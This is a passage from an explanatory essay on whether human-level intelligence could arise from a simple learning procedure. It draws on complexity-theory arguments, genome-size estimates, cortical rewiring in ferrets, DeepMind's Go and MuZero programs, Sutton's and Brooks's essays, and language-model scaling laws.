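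Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human but will differ from people in exponentially many situations. The proof depends on the standard but unproven assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. It also depends on Dr. Ingenia's method working in step 2, where the data come from the puzzle and have nothing to do with people.

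The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy considers this the central flaw. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the proof would work equally well for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It would then show that no program could feasibly learn to classify them, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn from every possible source. Human behaviour need not be one of the hard sources, because it has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves, for example, have to obey the rules of chess.

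Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only sources that a fast program can sample from, not every conceivable source. Guerzhoy replies that these still include gibberish that no person would produce, and the output of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. He also considers the defence that human behaviour may contain the hard cases, since people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt messages. But if the key is secret, other people can't predict the encrypted message either, and nobody thinks those people lack human intelligence because of that.

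Guerzhoy's criticism succeeds against the proof, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human-like cognition is learnable. Language models also make the conclusion hard to accept. The condition is only that a system do a little better than chance, and language models choose plausible next words far more often than that. But no single system can refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against them. Van Rooij and Guest continued to describe current AI systems as decoys in later work.

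Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, continue to call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible, and reject two kinds of reply to their book. One cites high benchmark scores, which they say are unreliable because test questions leak into training data and developers optimize for the tests. The other is theoretical and relies partly on the universal approximation theorems, which state that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This reply is weak because the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. But Landgrebe and Smith's own argument depends on their claim about modelling complex systems. Unlike Legg's theorem, that claim is about the physical world, and mathematics alone can't establish it.

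## What the genome and the cortex suggest

The human brain is the only working example of human-level general intelligence, and it grows from a single cell. If it learns by a general procedure, a child must inherit the instructions for building that procedure, and we can calculate an upper limit on the length of those instructions.

### Nielsen's calculation

Nielsen's estimate that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections comes from a short calculation in the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*:

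1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the difference comes to 250 million bits.
2. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits. English carries about 1 bit per letter, so this equals about 25 million words, or 30 King James Bibles.
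3. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Describing each one with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits. (At 64 bits a number, 10¹⁴ × 10 × 64 = 6.4 × 10¹⁶.)
4. The full wiring therefore needs about half a billion times as many bits as the inherited difference.

He concluded that genes can specify only the brain's broad architecture and basic principles, and that enough specialists working together could probably understand these.

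The calculation counts only the differences between humans and chimpanzees, because Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie there. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's lacks. If he is right, the important instructions are mostly in the DNA that humans and chimpanzees share. The conclusion about wiring holds either way, because the whole human genome contains only about 6 billion bits, less than a ten-millionth of 70 quadrillion.

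### The sum with complete ape genomes

The figure of 125 million matches the totals in *What makes us human* (Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn, 2006), which gives 35 million single-letter substitutions and about 90 million letters that only one of the two species has. Those totals relied on a draft of the chimpanzee genome that handled repetitive DNA poorly.

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly complete genomes for the chimpanzee and five other apes. Between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either did not line up with another species' genome or did not match it one to one, with the highest values in comparisons with gorillas. If the figure for chimpanzees is 12.5 per cent, that is about 390 million letters. Adding the 35 million substitutions gives 425 million letters, or 850 million bits. Half of that is 425 million bits, more than three times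 Nielsen's figure. Specifying the wiring would still take about 165 million times as many bits.

The new figure probably exaggerates the difference between the species. Yoo and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to repetitive DNA being hard to align. In one of the project's alignments, about 93 per cent of the human reference genome outside the sex chromosomes matched another person's one to one, and about 89 per cent matched a chimpanzee's. Repeated DNA also has a short description, because the repeated sequence only has to be described once. Some of it is important, though. Some duplicated genes that only humans have are associated with the evolution of the frontal cortex, but an extra copy of a gene takes very few bits to describe.

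Nielsen's method also leaves out the position of each change. Specifying 35 million places among 3 billion takes about 8 bits per place, or about 275 million bits in total. But roughly half of the changes presumably happened in the chimpanzee's ancestors rather than ours. These corrections change the total by a factor of a few at most, which makes little difference to a ratio in the hundreds of millions.

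### How short are the instructions?

The size of the estimate depends heavily on which parts of the genome one counts. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) uses an estimate by Anthony Berglas that is far lower than Nielsen's. Berglas started with the whole genome, 715 megabytes, and kept only the 1.5 per cent that encodes genes. He guessed that a tenth of this was related to intelligence and that 1 per cent of that tenth differed between humans and chimpanzees, which leaves 11 kilobytes. The table converts each estimate into lines of code, at 40 characters per line, for comparison with computer programs.

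| What the estimate counts | Bits | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Berglas: differences in genes related to intelligence | 90,000 | 280 |
| Nielsen: half of all differences from chimpanzees | 125 million | 390,000 |
| The same, using the complete ape genomes | 425 million | 1.3 million |
| The whole human genome | 6 billion | 19 million |

Berglas's estimate would fit easily within the thousand lines that Nielsen thought too few for artificial intelligence. The estimate is hard to defend because DNA outside the genes helps control when and where genes are active. Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn describe a study in which seven of twelve such control sequences worked differently in humans and chimpanzees. They describe another in which the region that had changed most in humans produces an RNA molecule, rather than a protein, in the developing cortex.

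Nielsen's own estimate is hundreds of times the length of a thousand-line program. But all these numbers are upper limits, since much of a genome can do nothing for the brain. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours.

DNA also needs a cell to read it. The cell corresponds to the computer U in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, or to the Python interpreter that runs *microgpt*, and is very complicated. Someone who had only the DNA sequence and knew no chemistry could not work out what it builds. This is a good objection to calling the genome a complete description of the brain. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with chimpanzees, whose cells work almost exactly as ours do. According to Mekel-Bobrov and Lahn, the average protein differs between humans and chimpanzees by only two amino acids, the units that make up proteins. The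 same cellular machinery also builds livers and kidneys, so it is unlikely to contain a hidden wiring diagram of the brain.

The calculation therefore undermines one argument for claim (a), that the learning procedure must be complicated. Having 100 trillion connections doesn't imply that the inherited instructions are equally long. But a few hundred million bits would still be a very complicated program, and the calculation doesn't show how much of it would be a learning procedure and how much would be knowledge that the genome supplies ready-made.

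### What animals can do at birth

A genome too small to list every connection could still contain compact rules that produce particular skills, so Nielsen's numbers are not enough to support his conclusion that genes specify only basic principles.

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has room to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table showing which connects to which would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million. Zador did the same calculation for the human brain. Identifying the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so 10¹⁴ connections need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold. He calls the compression of inborn abilities into so little DNA the "genomic bottleneck".

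Animals inherit a great deal of behaviour through the genome. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with tunnels of different lengths and layouts, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' burrow. Zador argues that natural selection favours innate ability. If two species end up equally capable, but one performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth and the other at 50 per cent, more of the first will survive to breed.

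Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning algorithms. The argument is strongest for short-lived animals. Humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other species, and he describes their behaviour as a mixture of the innate and the learned. For example, newborn babies can tell faces apart but have to learn which face belongs to whom.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" could specify a working neural network. They used a network with about 636,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, and gave each neuron a ten-bit label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two neurons as input and output the strength of the connection between them. They applied it to every pair of connected neurons to fill in the large network's weights.

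To find a good genome, the researchers trained the large network briefly, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the process 500 times. A genome of 1,973 numbers produced a network 322 times its size that identified 94 per cent of new digits correctly before any further training. A network with random weights gets about 10 per cent right, and a fully trained one gets about 98. A genome of only 613 numbers produced a network that scored 79 per cent.

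A harder task with small colour photographs gave a similar result. A genome 92 times smaller than the network produced 76 per cent accuracy before training, compared with 89 per cent after full training. In the video game *BeamRider*, performance remained excellent at about 3,500-fold compression.

These simulations weaken the argument that a small genome means the brain must learn nearly everything. They also bear on claim (b), that the finished mind must be complicated, because about 2,000 numbers were enough to describe a network with 636,000 weights. Counting connections can therefore greatly exaggerate how complicated a mind is, at least for a single narrow skill.

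The compression is still far below the factor of several hundred thousand that a human brain would require. The method also copies trained weights back into the genome, whereas animals can't write what they have learned into their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic but expect natural selection to have a similar overall effect. The inherited weights gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. The digit-reading network learned to recognize clothes somewhat more slowly than a network that started with random weights, apparently because its inherited weights were too specific. Transfer from the colour photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better.

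### The rewired ferrets

Nielsen's main evidence for common principles of learning comes from Mriganka Sur's group at MIT. In a normal ferret, signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex through a relay in the thalamus, and signals from the ears reach the auditory cortex through a neighbouring relay. Sur's group operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory relay. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, the surgery damaged one of the usual targets of the eye fibres and cut the fibres carrying signals from the ears. The auditory relay stayed connected to the auditory cortex, which then received signals from the eyes.

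The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map from low notes to high ones. Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found a two-dimensional map of the retina there instead. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, then found neurons grouped by the angle of the edges they responded to best. Such groups are typical of the visual cortex, where they form a more orderly map.

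To find out how the animals used these signals, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur studied ferrets with only one side of the brain rewired (*Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, 2000). As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the ferrets learned to go left when a light appeared to the normal side of the brain and right when they heard a sound. Then the researchers showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced it as a sound should have gone right, but the animals went left.

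In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer re-examine the experiments and agree that the ferrets relied on the rewired cortex to detect light. The ferrets could still identify lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, but not after they also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. But the task only required the ferrets to detect a light, so it didn't show that they used the new orientation map or could recognize shapes. Makin and Krakauer think the auditory cortex may simply have applied its existing ability to detect signals to a new kind of input. They note that the original researchers reached a similar conclusion.

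On that reading, the ferrets are better evidence that the two areas share a design than that the cortex can learn anything. The adaptation was also incomplete. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that rewiring changed the auditory cortex's links with the opposite side of the brain but not its connections from the thalamus. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons in the auditory cortex of ordinary ferrets also respond to light, so part of the rewired ferrets' response may build on connections that were already there.

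The auditory cortex can also come to respond to a new kind of input without surgery to redirect nerves. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 132 neurons in three ferrets that had lost much of their hearing when young. Touch activated 72 per cent of the neurons, compared with 1 per cent in ferrets that could hear.

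Research on deaf cats, however, suggests that an area of the cortex can switch to a different sense and still perform the same kind of task. *Functional and structural changes throughout the auditory system* describes two areas that normally help a cat locate sounds. In deaf cats, they helped to locate lights at the edge of vision, and deaf cats did this more accurately than hearing cats. The advantage disappeared when researchers temporarily switched off one of the areas. If the cortex were a blank, general-purpose learner, there would be no obvious reason for an area that normally locates sounds to end up locating lights rather than, for example, recognizing shapes.

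### One circuit or hundreds

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, repeats one basic circuit. On this view, every area performs much the same operation on whatever signals it receives, and the visual cortex is visual because its signals come from the eyes. The ferret results are what he would have expected. Zador finds the proposal attractive because one circuit copied many times takes little DNA to specify. He also notes that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring.

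The cortical circuit varies between areas. The layer that receives most of the input from the thalamus is thick in the visual cortex and thin in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Outside the cortex, the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, has a very different layout and its own types of cell. Minsky's point that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures is therefore a valid objection to the claim that the brain is a single circuit.

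Nielsen mentions two further reasons to expect many mechanisms. One is that all human cultures share some complex behaviours, including music, dance, pronouns and swearing. The other is that particular abilities tend to depend on the same places in everyone's brain. Damage to one small area, for instance, can permanently impair face recognition. But a shared location doesn't prove that the area evolved for its task. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has emphasized that readers use roughly the same patch of cortex to recognize written words, though writing is far too recent for an area to have evolved for it. Similar brains can come to use the same area for a task because they have had similar experiences.

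A few circuit designs, each repeated many times with local adjustments, would fit this evidence better than either Mountcastle's single circuit or hundreds of different designs. The number of regions would then be a poor guide to the number of learning procedures.

Two studies from 2025 provide some evidence for each side. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about half a billion connections, and found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other. This held across layers and visual areas, as we would expect if they shared a common circuit. But the mouse was an adult, so the map can't show how much of the pattern came from experience. Tjitse van der Molen and colleagues studied brain organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from human stem cells. The organoids had never received sensory input, yet their neurons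 fired in repeating sequences. Some structure in brain activity therefore appears without learning from the outside world, though a firing sequence is much simpler than a skill such as digging a burrow.

### Evolution as a learning procedure

Natural selection, which put the useful instructions in the genome, follows a short rule. Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution adjusts the genome from one generation to the next, and in the inner loop, each animal learns during its life. The outer loop has run for hundreds of millions of years, on quadrillions of individuals. All that counts is how many offspring an animal leaves, so each trial provides very little information, as do the rewards and punishments in Turing's plan for a child machine.

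A neural network with random starting weights has to do the work of both loops in training, which comparisons between machines and children often overlook. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would need one every three seconds, day and night, to receive that many in a year. Children learn from far fewer, but evolution has already prepared their brains. The human brain is therefore not an example of a short procedure that reached general intelligence from a blank start with one lifetime's experience.

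Zador expected engineers to need the brain's design principles too. He argued that what people call general intelligence is a specialized set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a similar structure could match it. In 2019 he pointed out that neural networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Transformers, whose design owes little to the cortex, have since learned to hold conversations and write programs, so a machine can acquire at least some of these abilities without brain-like wiring. Machines may still need people to supply some of the knowledge that evolution gave animals. Engineers can test that by building the same system with and without such knowledge.

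## Game-playing systems with and without human knowledge

Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs, most with less built-in human knowledge than the one before. The series is close to a controlled test of how much human knowledge such programs need. It began with Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. Earlier Go programs relied heavily on hand-made rules of thumb and had reached only strong amateur level.

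| Program | What people supplied | What it learned | Computation | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Rules, expert games, hand-made features | To predict experts' moves and judge positions, improving through self-play | 176 graphics processors to play, later 48 TPUs | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, then Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Rules, expert games, hand-made features | The same, with AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning procedure | 4 TPUs to play | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
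| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Rules, the board's grid and symmetries | To choose moves and judge positions, from self-play alone | 4 TPUs to play; 29 million practice games in 40 days | Beat Lee Sedol's opponent 100–0 after 3 days' training, and Master 89–11 after 40 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Rules and grid of each game | The same, for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) | 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games, 64 to train | Chess: 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses. Go: 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
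| MuZero (2019) | Input format, rewards, legal moves in the current position | Also to predict the consequences of moves | 1 million training steps; 12 hours for Atari | Matched AlphaZero; beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari video games |

A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a Google chip designed for neural networks.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo Zero has one network, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained from random weights. Given a position, the network puts out a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Training repeats four steps:

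1. Search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.
2. Play. The program chooses moves that the search tried often. It plays both sides until the game ends and the rules decide the winner.
3. Train. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its values closer to the actual results.
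4. Compare. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

At each point in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries across all moves. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

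Suppose there are two legal moves and c is 1. The network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. The search has tried A eight times, with an average value of 0.1, and B once, with a value of 0.5. A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/9 = 0.37 and B scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.8, so the search tries B next, even though the network gave A the higher probability. If B's average value stays high, B might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 tries.

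The network then trains on the search's verdict, which is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Its loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here v is the network's value and z is the result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the search's. With the original probabilities, the second part of the loss is about 1.26. It falls to 0.56 if the network comes to agree with the search. This is much like next-word training, except that the targets come from the program's own search and not from anything people wrote.

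The method works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, and a better network then makes the next search stronger. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of about ten to one. Without search, the network was rated only 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually favored some that professionals hadn't known. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long chains of captures that human beginners learn almost at once.

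### What the human games had contributed

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day. The self-taught network predicted 49 per cent of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 54 per cent for the network trained on human games, so it had apparently learned a different way of playing. But the network trained on human games didn't also train by self-play, so this comparison can't show whether human games help a program that does both.

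AlphaGo Master provides a better test because it started from human games and then used AlphaGo Zero's learning procedure. It also kept the hand-made features. Its rating was 4,858, which was 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's, and it lost their match 89–11. Human knowledge therefore gave no lasting advantage, though the two programs may not have trained for equally long. Human knowledge didn't prevent strong play either, since Master won all 60 of its games against professionals.

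AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol is less informative about the role of human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. The older program used one convolutional network to choose moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero combined the two into a single residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Silver and colleagues trained all four combinations of these designs on the same two million self-play games. The residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about 600 more.

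Together, these gains make up most of the 1,446 Elo points between the final AlphaGo Zero and the version that beat Lee Sedol. The two comparisons used different training runs, so subtracting the figures gives only a rough estimate, but much of the improvement clearly came from better design. The residual network came from image recognition and contains no knowledge of Go.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which did without another piece of human knowledge, the symmetry of Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change how good it is for either player, so AlphaGo Zero had trained on eight versions of each position. Chess lacks this symmetry, and AlphaZero didn't use it in chess, shogi or Go. It also used the same settings for each game, except for the amount of random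 exploration, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

AlphaZero's chess opponent, Stockfish, was a more modern program of the same kind as Deep Blue. It used hand-made measures of features such as king safety and pawn structure, a book of openings and a table of solved endgames. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000. They ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match wasn't a pure test of method, but it showed that a program didn't need centuries of chess knowledge.

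*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that the book's two goals, generality and strength, are compatible. The learning procedure is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

### Marcus's objection and MuZero

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disagreed because programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and the structure of the board. They had also built in convolution, which lets a network recognize the same pattern anywhere on the board. People who understood the games even decided to use symmetry for Go and drop it for chess.

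He contrasted these programs with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no tree search. He suspected that it would fail at Go. He wrote that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing system had. He expected further tasks to add to that machinery, with syntactic operations for language, geometry for three-dimensional scenes, and a theory of other minds for social problems. This is a version of claim (a), that the learning procedure must be complicated.

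The next year, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested the first part of that forecast. When AlphaZero considers a move, a simulator applies the rules and returns the resulting position. MuZero replaces the simulator with a network that learns three things:

- to turn what it sees into a list of numbers, its internal state
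- to turn a state and a possible move into a new state and a predicted reward
- to turn any state into move probabilities and a value.

During training, MuZero predicts five moves ahead and adjusts its weights according to the rewards, search results and outcomes that follow. Its internal state doesn't have to look like a board. In Go, its learned model worked as well as the real rules even when MuZero searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

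This largely answers Marcus's point about the rules. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves in the current position, but inside the search it has to learn which moves make sense. His forecast about Atari and board games also looks mostly wrong, since one procedure handled both. Schrittwieser and colleagues changed some settings between them. For example, the search ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and the program saw the last eight positions in Go and the last 32 screens in Atari.

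Tree search and convolution remain, and another experiment with MuZero supports Marcus on search. The experiment replaced MuZero's training on *Ms. Pac-Man* with a standard method that uses no search. The program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. So search helped even in a video game, where Marcus had thought it would have little value.

A basic tree search takes a page or two of code, and the same code works for chess and *Ms. Pac-Man*. Marcus is right that these systems aren't blank slates, but that is far from showing that a general learner needs a long list of special mechanisms. His other criticism still stands. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or say whether the position is symmetrical, and MuZero wasn't built to do any of these without further training.

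### Clear rewards and unlimited practice

Learning without human help is unusually easy in games, because the rules determine who has won and a program can play as many games as its owners can afford to run. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. MuZero's main Atari runs used 20 billion frames, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A version that reanalysed its old games used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was still about seven times that of human testers.

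Marcus pointed out that Go, chess and shogi hide nothing from the players and involve no chance. Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledged that MuZero doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. DeepMind (2017) hoped to apply similar techniques to "other structured problems", including protein folding and the search for new materials. Many human tasks have less structure. For example, researchers can't run a peace negotiation ten million times and score each result as a win or a loss.

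Silver went further in 2020 with three conjectures, which Li (2022) reports in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice*: that reinforcement learning is enough to define the problem of intelligence, that deep networks can represent and learn any computable function, and that the two together can solve the problem. Legg's theorem rules out the second conjecture if it means that one fixed program can learn everything computable. A weaker version, limited to the functions that matter to people, could still be true. The game results are encouraging, but they cover only a small and convenient subset of those functions.

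### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, used examples from games and several other fields to argue in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI research keeps repeating the same cycle. Researchers build in their own knowledge, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and eventually a method that relies on search and learning overtakes theirs because computing has become cheaper. Sutton thought most researchers plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve.

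Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" include speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. In Go, he wrote, efforts to avoid search by using human knowledge proved "irrelevant, or worse".

Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space, objects and other agents, are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", because the world is complex. He concluded that people should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. He accepts claim (b), that the finished mind must be complicated, and uses it against claim (a), because if the contents are endless, nobody can write them down and a machine will have to discover them.

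Sutton's essay is persuasive about the cases it describes, but he chose them, and some fit his argument less neatly than he suggested. Deep Blue's search used thousands of chess features, and the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had learned from human games. Sutton accepts that human knowledge helps in the short term, but he doesn't specify how long that is, so someone whose hand-built system is still ahead can't tell whether it will be overtaken in two years or forty. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's lesson to apply, and what to do about the rest.

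AlphaGo Zero needed far fewer chips to play than its predecessor, and the news report *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* quotes Silver as saying that "algorithms matter much more than either computing or data available". The comparison of network designs supports his claim. Sutton could reply that the better algorithms were also more general, and that AlphaZero soon used 5,000 TPUs to generate its games.

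In his 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that language models were the next example of the bitter lesson. He granted that they use huge amounts of computation, but said that they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge in the form of text. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, much as AlphaGo Zero overtook the programs that had studied human games. For the parallel to hold, these systems would need a substitute for the rules of Go, which determined whether AlphaGo Zero had won.

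### Brooks's reply

A few days after Sutton's essay appeared, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had moved into designing networks, assembling training data and choosing how to train. Convolution, for example, is a human insight about images, and making a network learn it from scratch would multiply the computation needed for training many times over. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to count only the human knowledge that researchers no longer built in.

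Brooks also thought some knowledge was still missing. A network for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and recognize red in almost any light. A larger set of labelled pictures might fix the problem, but Brooks said people would then be supplying the knowledge through the labels. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a system uses, including electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, he wrote, compared with 20 for a human brain.

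Brooks is right that people did a lot of the work. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, takes Brooks's point to be that no success on Sutton's list was pure search and learning. But a procedure can be hard to find and still be simple. Newton's law of gravitation took genius to find and fits on one line. Convolution and residual connections took years of research, but they are short to write down. They are also useful for photographs, Go and Atari. Brooks's point about labels is stronger where people supply the data, as they do for photographs and text, but it doesn't apply to AlphaGo Zero, which generated its own data.

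One reader commented under Brooks's post that both men were right, and that the trick is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Convolution does this fairly well, but a hand-made list of good Go moves may leave out good moves that no human has thought of.

### Learning rules found by machine

If people should build in only the methods of discovery, a machine might be able to discover those too. Li mentions 2021 work by John Co-Reyes and colleagues that automated the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. Their program evolved formulas for the loss, keeping and altering the ones that trained the best agents. One of the most successful formulas was very simple. It added a small multiple of the agent's prediction of future reward to the usual squared error in that prediction, which discourages overoptimism.

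Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind found a more powerful learning rule in 2025, but it isn't simple in this sense. They trained a population of agents in many different environments. A second network took each agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and produced targets for the agent's outputs. The researchers then adjusted this network so that agents trained with it would earn more reward. The resulting rule outperformed earlier human-designed rules, including MuZero's, on the Atari games, and also did well in environments that weren't used to discover it.

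That rule is a trained network, so writing it down means listing its weights, and no one can read it as a formula. This seems to support claim (a), since the best learning rule in the comparison was also by far the longest. But a human-written, gradient-based search produced the rule from experience, just as evolution, Zador's outer loop, produced the brain's ability to learn. So the rule's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much greater than that of the search program and the environments together. A shorter formula might work equally well.

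## Language models trained at increasing scale

Unlike MuZero, language models learn from text that people wrote, so they draw on far more human knowledge. They are still the most direct test of the scaling hypothesis, because between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI made one kind of network more than a thousand times larger and changed little about how it learned.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the size of the model by a given factor always divides the loss by the same amount. With plenty of data, the formula for a model with N weights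 was

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of weights, N, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The loss falls by about 5 per cent whether the model starts with a million weights or a billion.

A network's shape mattered much less than its size. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This counts against the idea that good prediction depends on a precise arrangement of parts, though most of the networks were transformers, and Kaplan and colleagues measured only their loss.

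Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued for another hundredfold increase in computation, up to GPT-3. Their fitted formula was

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

where C is computation in petaflop/s-days. One of these is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Gwern used the formula to look ahead:

- GPT-3, with 3,640 petaflop/s-days: 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73
- a model with a thousand times more: 2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048 ≈ 1.24

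These losses are in nats, which use the natural logarithm of the probability, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A loss of 1.73 nats is equivalent to guessing among 5.7 equally likely tokens, and 1.24 to guessing among 3.5. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 10 per cent, so halving it takes nearly two million times as much computation. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 the loss fell by a quarter, from about 2.3 nats to 1.73. Gwern wrote that it had halved, from about 3.3, but he seems to have compared GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in nats.

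The formula can't hold forever. With enough computation it would give a loss close to zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly, because a writer could nearly always have continued in several ways. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten at some point, though they saw no sign of this in their data.

### The Chinchilla correction

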